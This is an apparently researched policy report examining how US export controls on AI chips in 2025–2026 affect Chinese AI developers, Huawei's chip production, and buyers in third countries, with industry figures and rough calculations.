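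Tencent expects the November rule to hurt training new AI models much more than running finished ones. Its president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably slow development of the company's next model. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, expected no substantial effect on cloud revenue because the cloud business mostly runs finished models, which now need only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* quotes both). Both men were speaking to investors and had reason to play down the damage, so Lau's admission about training is more persuasive than Mitchell's reassurance about revenue.

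Tencent's spending also suggests that lack of money isn't the only constraint on Chinese companies. It invested 81.4 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. If it could spend that much once supply was available, short supply may have limited its earlier budgets, although the totals don't show how much it spent on chips.

Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the September quarter to 60.97 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Chief executive Eddie Wu forecast slower cloud growth of 30% to 45% for the next financial year and said the new US rule would affect products and services. HK01 reports that he expected 2027 and 2028 to be perhaps the tightest years for computing power in China. If the September quarter is typical and growth would otherwise have stayed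 at 53%, the lower forecast means 20 to 56 billion yuan (about $3 billion to $8 billion) less revenue in a year. Some of that slowdown would probably have happened anyway, since such rapid growth is hard to sustain.

### Start-ups that build on other people's models

Most Chinese AI start-ups build products such as language tutors or accounting assistants on existing large models rather than training their own. Jia Zijian, who founded the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that the latest restrictions had barely affected such firms. Even start-ups that train their own specialised models "don’t need very high-end computing power", he said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

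He is one founder describing his own part of the industry only days after the rule took effect. But his account is plausible, because a company can adapt an open-weight model with a few chips or rent access to a finished one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI cheaply.

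A chip shortage still affects these firms indirectly. When Tencent kept chips for itself in 2025, its cloud customers had less to rent. A tutoring company that uses DeepSeek's model over the internet pays DeepSeek's price and waits when its servers are busy. If the next flagship models arrive six months late, the products built on them will probably improve later too.

A start-up that wants to train a large model from scratch is in a much worse position, because it competes for scarce chips with companies that own data centres and can borrow against them. Controls on rented computing may therefore protect China's leading AI companies from new competitors at home, although nobody has measured this.

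### Universities and hospitals

There is least evidence about universities and hospitals, whose work is easiest to defend as civilian. C4ADS found that research institutions have bought restricted chips through resellers. Those purchases are evidence of demand, but they don't show how many projects went without the chips.

Many academic projects need only modest hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analyzes papers from leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many graphics processors they used, only 11.7% used nine or more, so the rest could in principle have run on one eight-chip server. The papers with the largest computing resources tended to involve industry.

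Those figures cover researchers worldwide, so they don't show what a laboratory in Wuhan can obtain. Published papers are also a misleading measure of scarcity. A professor who can't get sixteen chips may choose a question that needs four, and her paper won't show that she wanted more.

Two papers show signs of this kind of adjustment. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested whether discarded cryptocurrency-mining cards could run AI models, partly to relieve shortages in mainland China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models, running them on small devices and adjusting only a few of a model's parameters for a new task.

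Hospitals also face Chinese legal restrictions on sending sensitive data abroad. ZDNet Korea reports that these restrictions keep the training of customised models in China. A hospital that wanted to train on patient records could therefore gain little from renting chips in Johor, even when renting was unrestricted. It has to rely on chips in China, so the limits on direct shipments affect it more than the new rule on renting.

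### What the statistical studies can show

The effect of the October 2022 controls is difficult to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and companies and universities worldwide changed their work in response. Simply comparing Chinese AI papers from before and after the controls would mix the effects of the two events. A good study needs a comparison group that went through the same AI boom without the restrictions.

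Jin and colleagues compared projects associated with China and the United States on the software site GitHub. They counted "forks", which are personal copies that developers make of a project in order to change it. Around major US policy events, projects related to language models and associated with China gained an average of 0.143 forks a week, against 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference amounts to about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. It was widest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

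This suggests that Chinese developers turned to open models when access to foreign technology became less certain, though Jin and colleagues claim only an association. US policy and US companies' releases also affected American developers, so they are an imperfect comparison group. China's government was also promoting open-source software at the time, and DeepSeek's success gave developers another reason to copy Chinese projects. A fork takes one click and may never lead to anything useful.

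An older rule allows a cleaner comparison. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2007 US restrictions on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had proposed restricting 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The study compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped goods. It measured how much more or less the first group changed after 2007 than the second, adjusting for each firm's usual level and for local conditions in each year.

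Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled.

These effects are large, but BIS didn't choose the goods at random, since it considered their military relevance and whether other countries sold them. Higher research spending also doesn't mean a firm is better off, because a firm that must reinvent a machine it used to buy will spend more on research and may end up with a worse one. The result may not carry over to AI chips, because buyers in 2022 had few good substitutes for them.

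*Technological Decoupling*, by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, is less encouraging for firms that work across borders. It finds that US sanctions in particular fields of technology reduced the patent output of Chinese firms with American collaborators, and of American firms with Chinese ones. The two studies can both be right, because a company that loses a component may try to replace it, but the knowledge and ideas lost with a research partner can't be bought from a local supplier.

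### Did scarcity produce efficiency?

Chinese developers have become known for getting good results from limited hardware, and many people credit the controls. Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek OCR* (2025) reports that a researcher who had worked in both countries said American laboratories have plenty of chips and focus on scale, while Chinese ones focus on performance per chip. Chan likewise told Congress that Chinese developers pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity".

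One of their main techniques is called mixture of experts. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process each word-piece. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called "experts". For each word-piece, the model scores the experts with a small routing calculation, runs only the few with the highest scores, and combines their results.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, at a time, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion word-pieces. The usual rule of six operations per parameter gives

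6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

which is about one and a half times the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model in the first section. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would take about 33 times as much. The true saving is smaller, because a conventional model could match V4-Pro's performance with far fewer than 1.6 trillion parameters.

Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic a model needs but not the memory, because all the experts must stay loaded in case the router selects them. That suits the H20, which is much stronger in memory than in arithmetic.

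DeepSeek reports that V4 also handles long documents more efficiently. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each word-piece so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. V4 compresses these results and, in some of its layers, uses only the most relevant ones. DeepSeek estimates that, after a text of a million word-pieces, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the stored data that its predecessor, V3.2, needed for each new word-piece. The savings are smaller for short questions.

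Much of this would probably have happened without the controls. Google researchers were building mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, five years before the first chip rule. American companies also want to cut costs, and Chan notes that they are working with chipmakers on 4-bit formats. Stanford's AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. DeepSeek attributes V4's design to the computing power needed to process long texts, a problem every developer has.

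The controls more plausibly affected how hard Chinese developers worked on the problem and which solutions they chose. The shift in research topics and the work on running models on H20s both support this. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives an earlier example, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which ran on H20s. The paper argues that such efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. But Tencent could buy H20s legally at the time, so the example partly reflects where BIS had set its threshold.

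Efficiency also doesn't make up for a shortage of chips, especially when developers publish their methods. If DeepSeek finds a way to do the same work with a quarter of the arithmetic, an American company with six times as many chips can use it too. Both then get four times as much done, and the American company still does six times as much as DeepSeek.

### How far Chinese models trail

Analysts usually express the gap as the number of months since the leading models reached the followers' current level. Estimates for 2026 range from three to seven months, but they don't all measure the same thing. The two estimates attributed to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* are the outlet's summaries of other people's work.

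| Estimate by | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, from any country | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek | By June 2026 | V4-Pro with the best American models, on reasoning | About 3 to 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Two leading Chinese models with the frontier, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, relayed by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models with the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
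| Epoch AI, relayed by Tom's Hardware | By November 2026 | Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap seems to have widened in the autumn. Tom's Hardware reports that the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of the apparent widening comes from a recent change to the tests that somewhat lowered the Chinese models' standing. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could reach nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation.

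A Chinese model can still come first on a single test. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for DeepSeek's model on a programming test, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and differences this small mean little. A shortage of chips is also likely to show first in how many customers a company can serve at once, which programming tests don't measure.

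### Why a large gap in chips can leave a small gap in models

A sixfold difference in computing power sounds as though it should put China many years behind. It doesn't, because the leaders' computing power grows so fast that they had only a sixth as much themselves fairly recently. As a rough guide,

delay in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

A large gap in chips can amount to a delay of only months. If the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold each year, a country with a sixth as much is ln 6 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.3 years, behind. If better methods, available to both sides, also triple what each chip can achieve every year, the combined growth is twelvefold and the delay falls to about nine months. These growth rates are only illustrative.

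The estimated gap is mostly smaller than nine months, so other factors must be helping Chinese developers. A country's total is a poor guide to what one company puts into one model. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, while a Chinese developer can concentrate on a single flagship. A follower can also skip experiments that the leaders have already shown to fail. Chinese developers were also "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models", Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP in an article carried by The Straits Times. The small gap therefore reflects leaky controls, and we can't infer from it what strict ones would do.

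American companies offer another explanation, which is that Chinese developers copy their models through distillation. A developer sends a model a very large number of questions, often through many accounts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the developer worked examples of difficult reasoning without paying experts to write them or discovering them by trial and error.

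In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns. It named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies it held responsible, according to The Business Times. OpenAI has also accused people connected with Moonshot of distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot and have a commercial interest in the charge. However, one of Reuters' sources said that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's work, and that the company had turned to models from Google and Meta instead. If that is true, distillation had been helping Moonshot.

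Distillation can't have supplied everything. If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 1,000 word-pieces, they would total 200 billion, or 0.6% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. Good examples are much more useful than ordinary text in post-training, but they don't replace pretraining. Chan also argues that distillation has limits, and that Chinese developers' published work contains real innovations, which American researchers recognise.

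### What users elsewhere gain

Chinese developers publish the parameters, or weights, of many of their best models, while most leading American models are available only as paid services. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, keep private data on their own machines and change the model for a particular job. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and takes up about 142 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it just fits on two H100s, and smaller models need far less memory.

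Much of the benefit goes to people outside China. Chan told Congress that teams in Japan and Africa build on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Airbnb's customer-service assistant relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive has described as fast, capable and inexpensive. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face's chief executive put their share at 41%, according to *The Open Weight Advantage*. Downloads are a loose measure of use, though, because a company may download a model many times or never run it.

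Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the United States and China use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The models are almost absent from US patents, which Jin and colleagues attribute partly to companies' legal caution, so American businesses may use them more than the patents suggest. They also found that versions adapted by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, especially among smaller models. Users can therefore benefit from improvements that developers in other countries make to Chinese models.

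The controls may have encouraged this openness. Mint points out that a company that lacks the chips to serve its customers can publish the model and let others run it on theirs. An American hosting firm can buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek can't. But Chinese policy favoured open-source software before the chip controls, and giving a model away is a common way for a newcomer to win users from established companies.

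When Chinese developers run short of computing power, it also affects foreign users. If a shortage delays Moonshot's open release of Kimi K4 by six months, a hospital in Brazil that runs Kimi on its own servers will wait six months longer for the improvement, just as a hospital in Beijing will.

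## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Because of the controls on AI chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But separate controls on chipmaking tools and memory have kept these companies from making enough chips to meet demand. Huawei's AI chip sales are still growing quickly.

### Nvidia's argument and the reply

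In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said they had given Chinese chipmakers the drive and the government support to catch up. On this view, if Alibaba can't buy Nvidia's chips, it will buy Huawei's, even if they are worse. Huawei can then spend the revenue on developing better chips, while Alibaba's engineers find the faults in Huawei's software. After some years Huawei has a product that can compete with Nvidia's anywhere, which it might not have had if Chinese companies could have kept buying American chips.

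Recent sales fit this account. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It bases this forecast on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In late 2024, Nvidia still supplied most of the AI chips that Chinese cloud companies used. Huang now puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. That figure can only refer to new legal sales, since Chinese companies still run many older, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

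People who dispute Nvidia's argument that the controls speed up China's chip industry usually point out that Beijing wanted to replace American chips long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. This history weakens Nvidia's argument but doesn't refute it, because a government that wants domestic chips also needs companies willing to buy them, and before the controls most Chinese cloud companies preferred Nvidia's. The first US sanctions on Huawei also date from 2019, so some of the earlier effort was itself a response to American pressure.

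Events since December 2025 are a better test, because the United States then agreed to license the H200 and Beijing effectively kept it out. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Huawei was gaining customers while H200 shipments stalled. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) links the two chipmakers' growth to Beijing's push for self-reliance. Huawei would therefore have had some protection from Nvidia even without the American controls. But by 2026 it had already had three years of protected sales, and Beijing might have been less willing to refuse the H200 if Huawei had had no substitute to offer.

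Extra demand also helps Huawei only if it can make more chips, and prices suggest that it can't make many more at present. The price of the Ascend 950PR, its main product in 2026, reportedly rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released V4. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the price of the newer 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage. That month Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company couldn't meet even Chinese demand and wouldn't be able to expand abroad in the short term, according to the Taiwanese outlet SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026).

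In the short run, another lost Nvidia sale probably raises the price of Huawei's Ascend chips more than the number produced. Over several years, higher prices can pay for new factories, so Nvidia's argument is stronger over that period. Huawei is adding two factories of its own. The same mechanism applies to Chinese toolmakers. China reportedly requires companies that build or expand chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to The Tech Portal's *TSMC secures annual US licence to import chipmaking equipment for China operations* (2026). China has also launched three state-backed funds worth more than 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) for chips and other advanced technology.

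Withholding finished chips therefore raises demand for Huawei's, while withholding chipmaking tools and memory limits how many Huawei can make. Someone can agree with Nvidia about the chip controls and still support the controls on tools and memory.

### Lithography and yield

A chip factory projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer to mark out the circuits. The most advanced machines for this use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never had permission to ship one to China.

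Huawei depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, which uses older machines with 193-nanometre light. SMIC can still produce fine lines by splitting one layer of the pattern across several exposures. Each exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so the chips cost more to make and a larger share of them fail. SMIC makes Huawei's 950PR chip with a process in the 7-nanometre class (these names label generations of technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations). Tom's Hardware reports that this process produces substantially fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC's equivalents.

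The share of chips that work is called the yield. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer:

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of one die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and D is the number of defects per unit of area. For a die of 6 square centimetres, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of about 55%, and 0.3 gives about 17%. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rates, so these are only examples. They show why large AI chips suffer more than phone chips: at the higher defect rate, a die of 1 square centimetre would still have a yield of 74%. Designers can recover some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.

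Low yield makes Huawei's Ascend chips expensive, but it may not be what limits how many Huawei can make. About 90 dies of 6 square centimetres fit on a standard wafer, so a 17% yield gives about 15 working dies. At 20,000 wafers a month, that would be 3.6 million working dies a year. Huawei is reportedly aiming to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Even if each needed two such dies, SMIC could supply enough for more than twice that many chips.

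In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most a third of it. The capacity estimate may be too high, since Tom's Hardware puts SMIC's capacity for everything at 22 nanometres and below at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more, which would leave much less for the most advanced chips.

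### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is probably the tighter limit. Factories make high-bandwidth memory by stacking several thin memory chips and running thousands of vertical connections through them. One bad layer can ruin the stack. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

No Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships chips with what it calls its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer. Epoch AI considers memory the main bottleneck and expects that China's efforts to make its own will not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

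Huawei's latest plans may show the effect of the controls. The company sells its Ascend AI chips in "supernodes", large groups of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip. The supernode it announced in September 2026 for its next generation, the Ascend 960, links 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488. Experts cited by SETN blame shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity, though a smaller machine is also easier to build and sell.

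### How Ascends compare with Nvidia's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The makers' own figures for 8-bit arithmetic are consistent with this, at about 1,000 trillion operations a second for the 950 and 1,980 trillion for the H100.

Estimates for the previous chip, the Ascend 910C, vary more. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* cites a February 2026 study by the bank MUFG that puts its computing speed close to the H100's and its memory speed somewhat lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the chip reached only 60% of an H100's performance. The two findings are compatible because MUFG compared specifications, while DeepSeek measured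 performance on inference. The chip could well do worse in training.

If Huawei makes its 750,000 950PR chips and each does half the work of an H100, together they will equal 375,000 H100s. That is near the top of the Institute for Progress's range for Huawei's 2026 output, and about 2% of what the institute expected American companies to produce.

Huawei has brought its next chips forward. It now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than before, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, with performance roughly doubling each time (City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026)). An Ascend 980 would equal about four H100s, while Nvidia's Blackwell B200, which began shipping around the end of 2024, already equals two and a half. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four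 years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Peddie (2026) warns in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei still needs to support some of its numbers with a datasheet.

### Foreign parts, tools and software

Huawei's output has also been a poor measure of what Chinese factories can do, because some of its dies came from Taiwan. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and later stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

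Huawei stockpiled these dies. Its production targets for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in inventory, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by the IEEE Communications Society. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC-made dies to run out within nine months. If that forecast was right, Huawei has depended almost entirely on SMIC since about the middle of 2026, and its output from now on will be better evidence of China's own capacity.

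Chinese companies stockpiled memory too. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and others were buying up Samsung's HBM ahead of the expected controls, which took effect that December. Memory can also enter China inside a finished chip. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the H200 uses a type of HBM that exporters cannot legally send to China on its own. A licensed H200 therefore brings in 141 GB of memory that Huawei could not import separately.

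Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking tools, used its South Korean subsidiary to ship $126 million worth of equipment to SMIC without the licences required because SMIC is on the Entity List. In 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of $252 million, twice the value of the goods. The manufacturer made the shipments itself, so they involved no front company or false label, unlike the chip-smuggling cases. The penalty doesn't get the machines back, and they can keep processing wafers for many years.

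Design software, which engineers use to lay out and check the billions of transistors on a modern chip, is even easier to move because a supplier can deliver it as a download. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, another Californian company, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for sales to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of its work on supercomputers. The case is evidence that controlled software reached a military customer, but not that Huawei used it to design its Ascend chips. The BIS rule of December 2024 clarified the controls on software keys, the codes that unlock such programs after delivery.

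### The new rules for chip designers and factories

The Sophgo case exposed a weakness in the factory checks, because TSMC knew who had ordered the chips but not who would end up with them. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A designer that BIS had approved or authorised could attest that the chip was below the performance threshold. An approved packaging firm could verify the number of transistors, or the factory could do so itself if it packaged the chip outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries.

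The remote-access rule removes the two transistor-count options for designers that are located, or have a parent company, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or the five countries newly added to the destination test, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The presumption covers chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below that meet certain transistor counts. The rule also requires a licence for any upper-tier chip made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chip is going.

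The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves chip designers individually, while "authorised" status depends mainly on location. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that an authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which contain close US partners, and no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also give the factory information to pass on to BIS. Under an April 2026 rule, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), designers must have applied for full approval to keep authorised status after 31 December 2026, and the application preserves it for only 180 days.

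Israel is in neither of those country groups. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers of advanced chips will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. If an unapproved start-up in Tel Aviv designed an upper-tier AI chip for reading hospital scans and had TSMC make it, TSMC would need a licence to send the finished chips to the start-up. A competitor in Munich could receive the same kind of chip after supplying the required information.

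Israel is not short of American chips. Nvidia said on 30 November that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its newest processors there by 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The rule therefore puts an Israeli designer at a disadvantage to Nvidia in its own country, which has no obvious connection to keeping chips from China.

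The effect in China was quick. TSMC is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtain US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Some Chinese AI designers could still order 7-nanometre chips before this, but most will now have to use 28- or 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

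The presumption also affects chips not meant for data centres. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had held back several shipments for designers inside and outside China while it checked them, and a source told the newspaper that the rule affected processors for phones and self-driving cars (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). TSMC has not confirmed the pause (The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*, 2026), and nobody has said how many shipments it held or for how long.

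SMIC is the obvious alternative for Chinese chip designers that lose access to TSMC. This gives SMIC more customers, which fits Nvidia's argument. But the designers also have to compete with Huawei for the same wafers, so China's total output of AI chips may not rise for some time.

### What switching costs a civilian developer

Most AI researchers write their programs in a general toolkit such as PyTorch, which calls short routines, known as kernels, written for each type of chip. Nvidia's kernels are part of CUDA, which developers have been testing and improving since 2007. Huawei's equivalent is called CANN. A laboratory that uses a standard model may need to change little to switch to Huawei's chips, but one that has invented a new operation has to rewrite the kernel, check that it gives the same results and make it fast. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on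 compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

DeepSeek's experience shows how much harder training is than inference. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025, citing people with knowledge of the work, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Ascends for inference.

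Inference went much better with V4 in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model so it could adapt its systems, and that Alibaba and Tencent were offering V4 through their clouds within hours of its release. A company that uses V4 through a cloud service doesn't have to rewrite anything, because DeepSeek and Huawei have already done the work. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. But Inc. Russia reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading developers were still training on Nvidia chips and using Chinese ones mainly for inference.

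Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, a relatively small image model, entirely on Huawei hardware. This is the company's own claim, and an image model of that size needs far less computing power than a flagship language model. But it suggests that a well-staffed company can train a useful specialised model without Nvidia chips. Z.ai had a strong reason to try because it has been on the Entity List since January 2025.

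Switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips is a bigger burden for smaller organisations, relative to their size. If Huawei's Ascend 910C is 60% as fast as an H100, a job that takes 30 days on a server with eight H100s will take 50 days on one with eight 910Cs. Adapting the software takes weeks more, and a university can't expect Huawei to send a team of engineers to help.

Huawei's Ascend chips also use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip 910C supernode drew about 560 kilowatts to perform 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, while Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack drew 145 kilowatts to perform 180 quadrillion. By those figures, Huawei's system needed about 2.3 times as much power per operation. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra consumption matters less to the country than to a hospital or university that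 pays its own power bill.

Some civilian users will have little choice but to use Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips, and had told projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign ones. Public universities and hospitals are more likely than a company like Tencent to depend on such data centres. Even if the US licensed the H200 for export, they could not use it there unless Beijing also relaxed its rule.

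## What do the controls cost researchers and companies in third countries?

The US rules against smuggling chips and renting them to Chinese firms also affect what researchers and companies outside China can buy, even though most of them do neither. So far the rules have mostly caused delay and uncertainty, mainly for buyers who want to own their chips rather than rent them from an American company.

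The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. The rule of November 2026 sets no limit on quantity but requires buyers in five countries to have a licence unless they are American-owned.

### National caps under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was the first attempt to control AI chips almost everywhere. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while letting buyers that accepted safety and security conditions obtain large clusters of chips.

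The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have faced few limits. China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries would have stayed largely cut off. All other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), were in the middle group.

Each country in the middle group had a default cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027 together. An H100 scores 15,840, so the cap came to

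790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900

or about 50,000 H100s. In Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, it came to 272 racks, or about 19,600 chips. The cap was the same for small and large countries. It would have allowed Singapore one H100 for every 120 people and Brazil one for every 4,300.

Under an exception for small orders, a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the national cap. Large data-centre companies could apply for a special status that gave them a separate allowance if they met security conditions. A university in São Paulo that wanted a few dozen chips would have had some extra paperwork but no real shortage.

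The caps would have affected the data-centre industry much more. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents of new computing power, probably for Chinese tenants, in Johor and Batam between January and October 2026. The default caps for Malaysia and Indonesia together would have allowed a seventh of that.

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out. The European Commission objected because the rule split the European Union by putting Germany in the first group and Poland in the second. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

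The department promised a replacement. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump administration's next wave of China AI chip export rules*, the administration was considering separate deals with each country, which could make chips part of trade negotiations. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, warned that such deals would take an enormous amount of time and could be "potentially worse than the current diffusion framework". The UAE's experience supports his point about time, since it agreed a technology framework with the United States in May 2025 and BIS eased the chip rules for it fourteen months later.

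For many other buyers the wait was harmless, because in the meantime they could import chips freely. So could companies that served Chinese customers.

Mondaq's legal commentary *Post-Recission* (2025) predicted that the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule would be less burdensome and cover more narrowly defined chips and users, though it also mentioned reports of draft controls on Malaysia and Thailand. The November 2026 rule was stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule for small buyers in those two countries.

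### The licence for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The rule removed the exception for small orders, so a single H100 can need a licence. The exception for manufacturing remains, as do several others.

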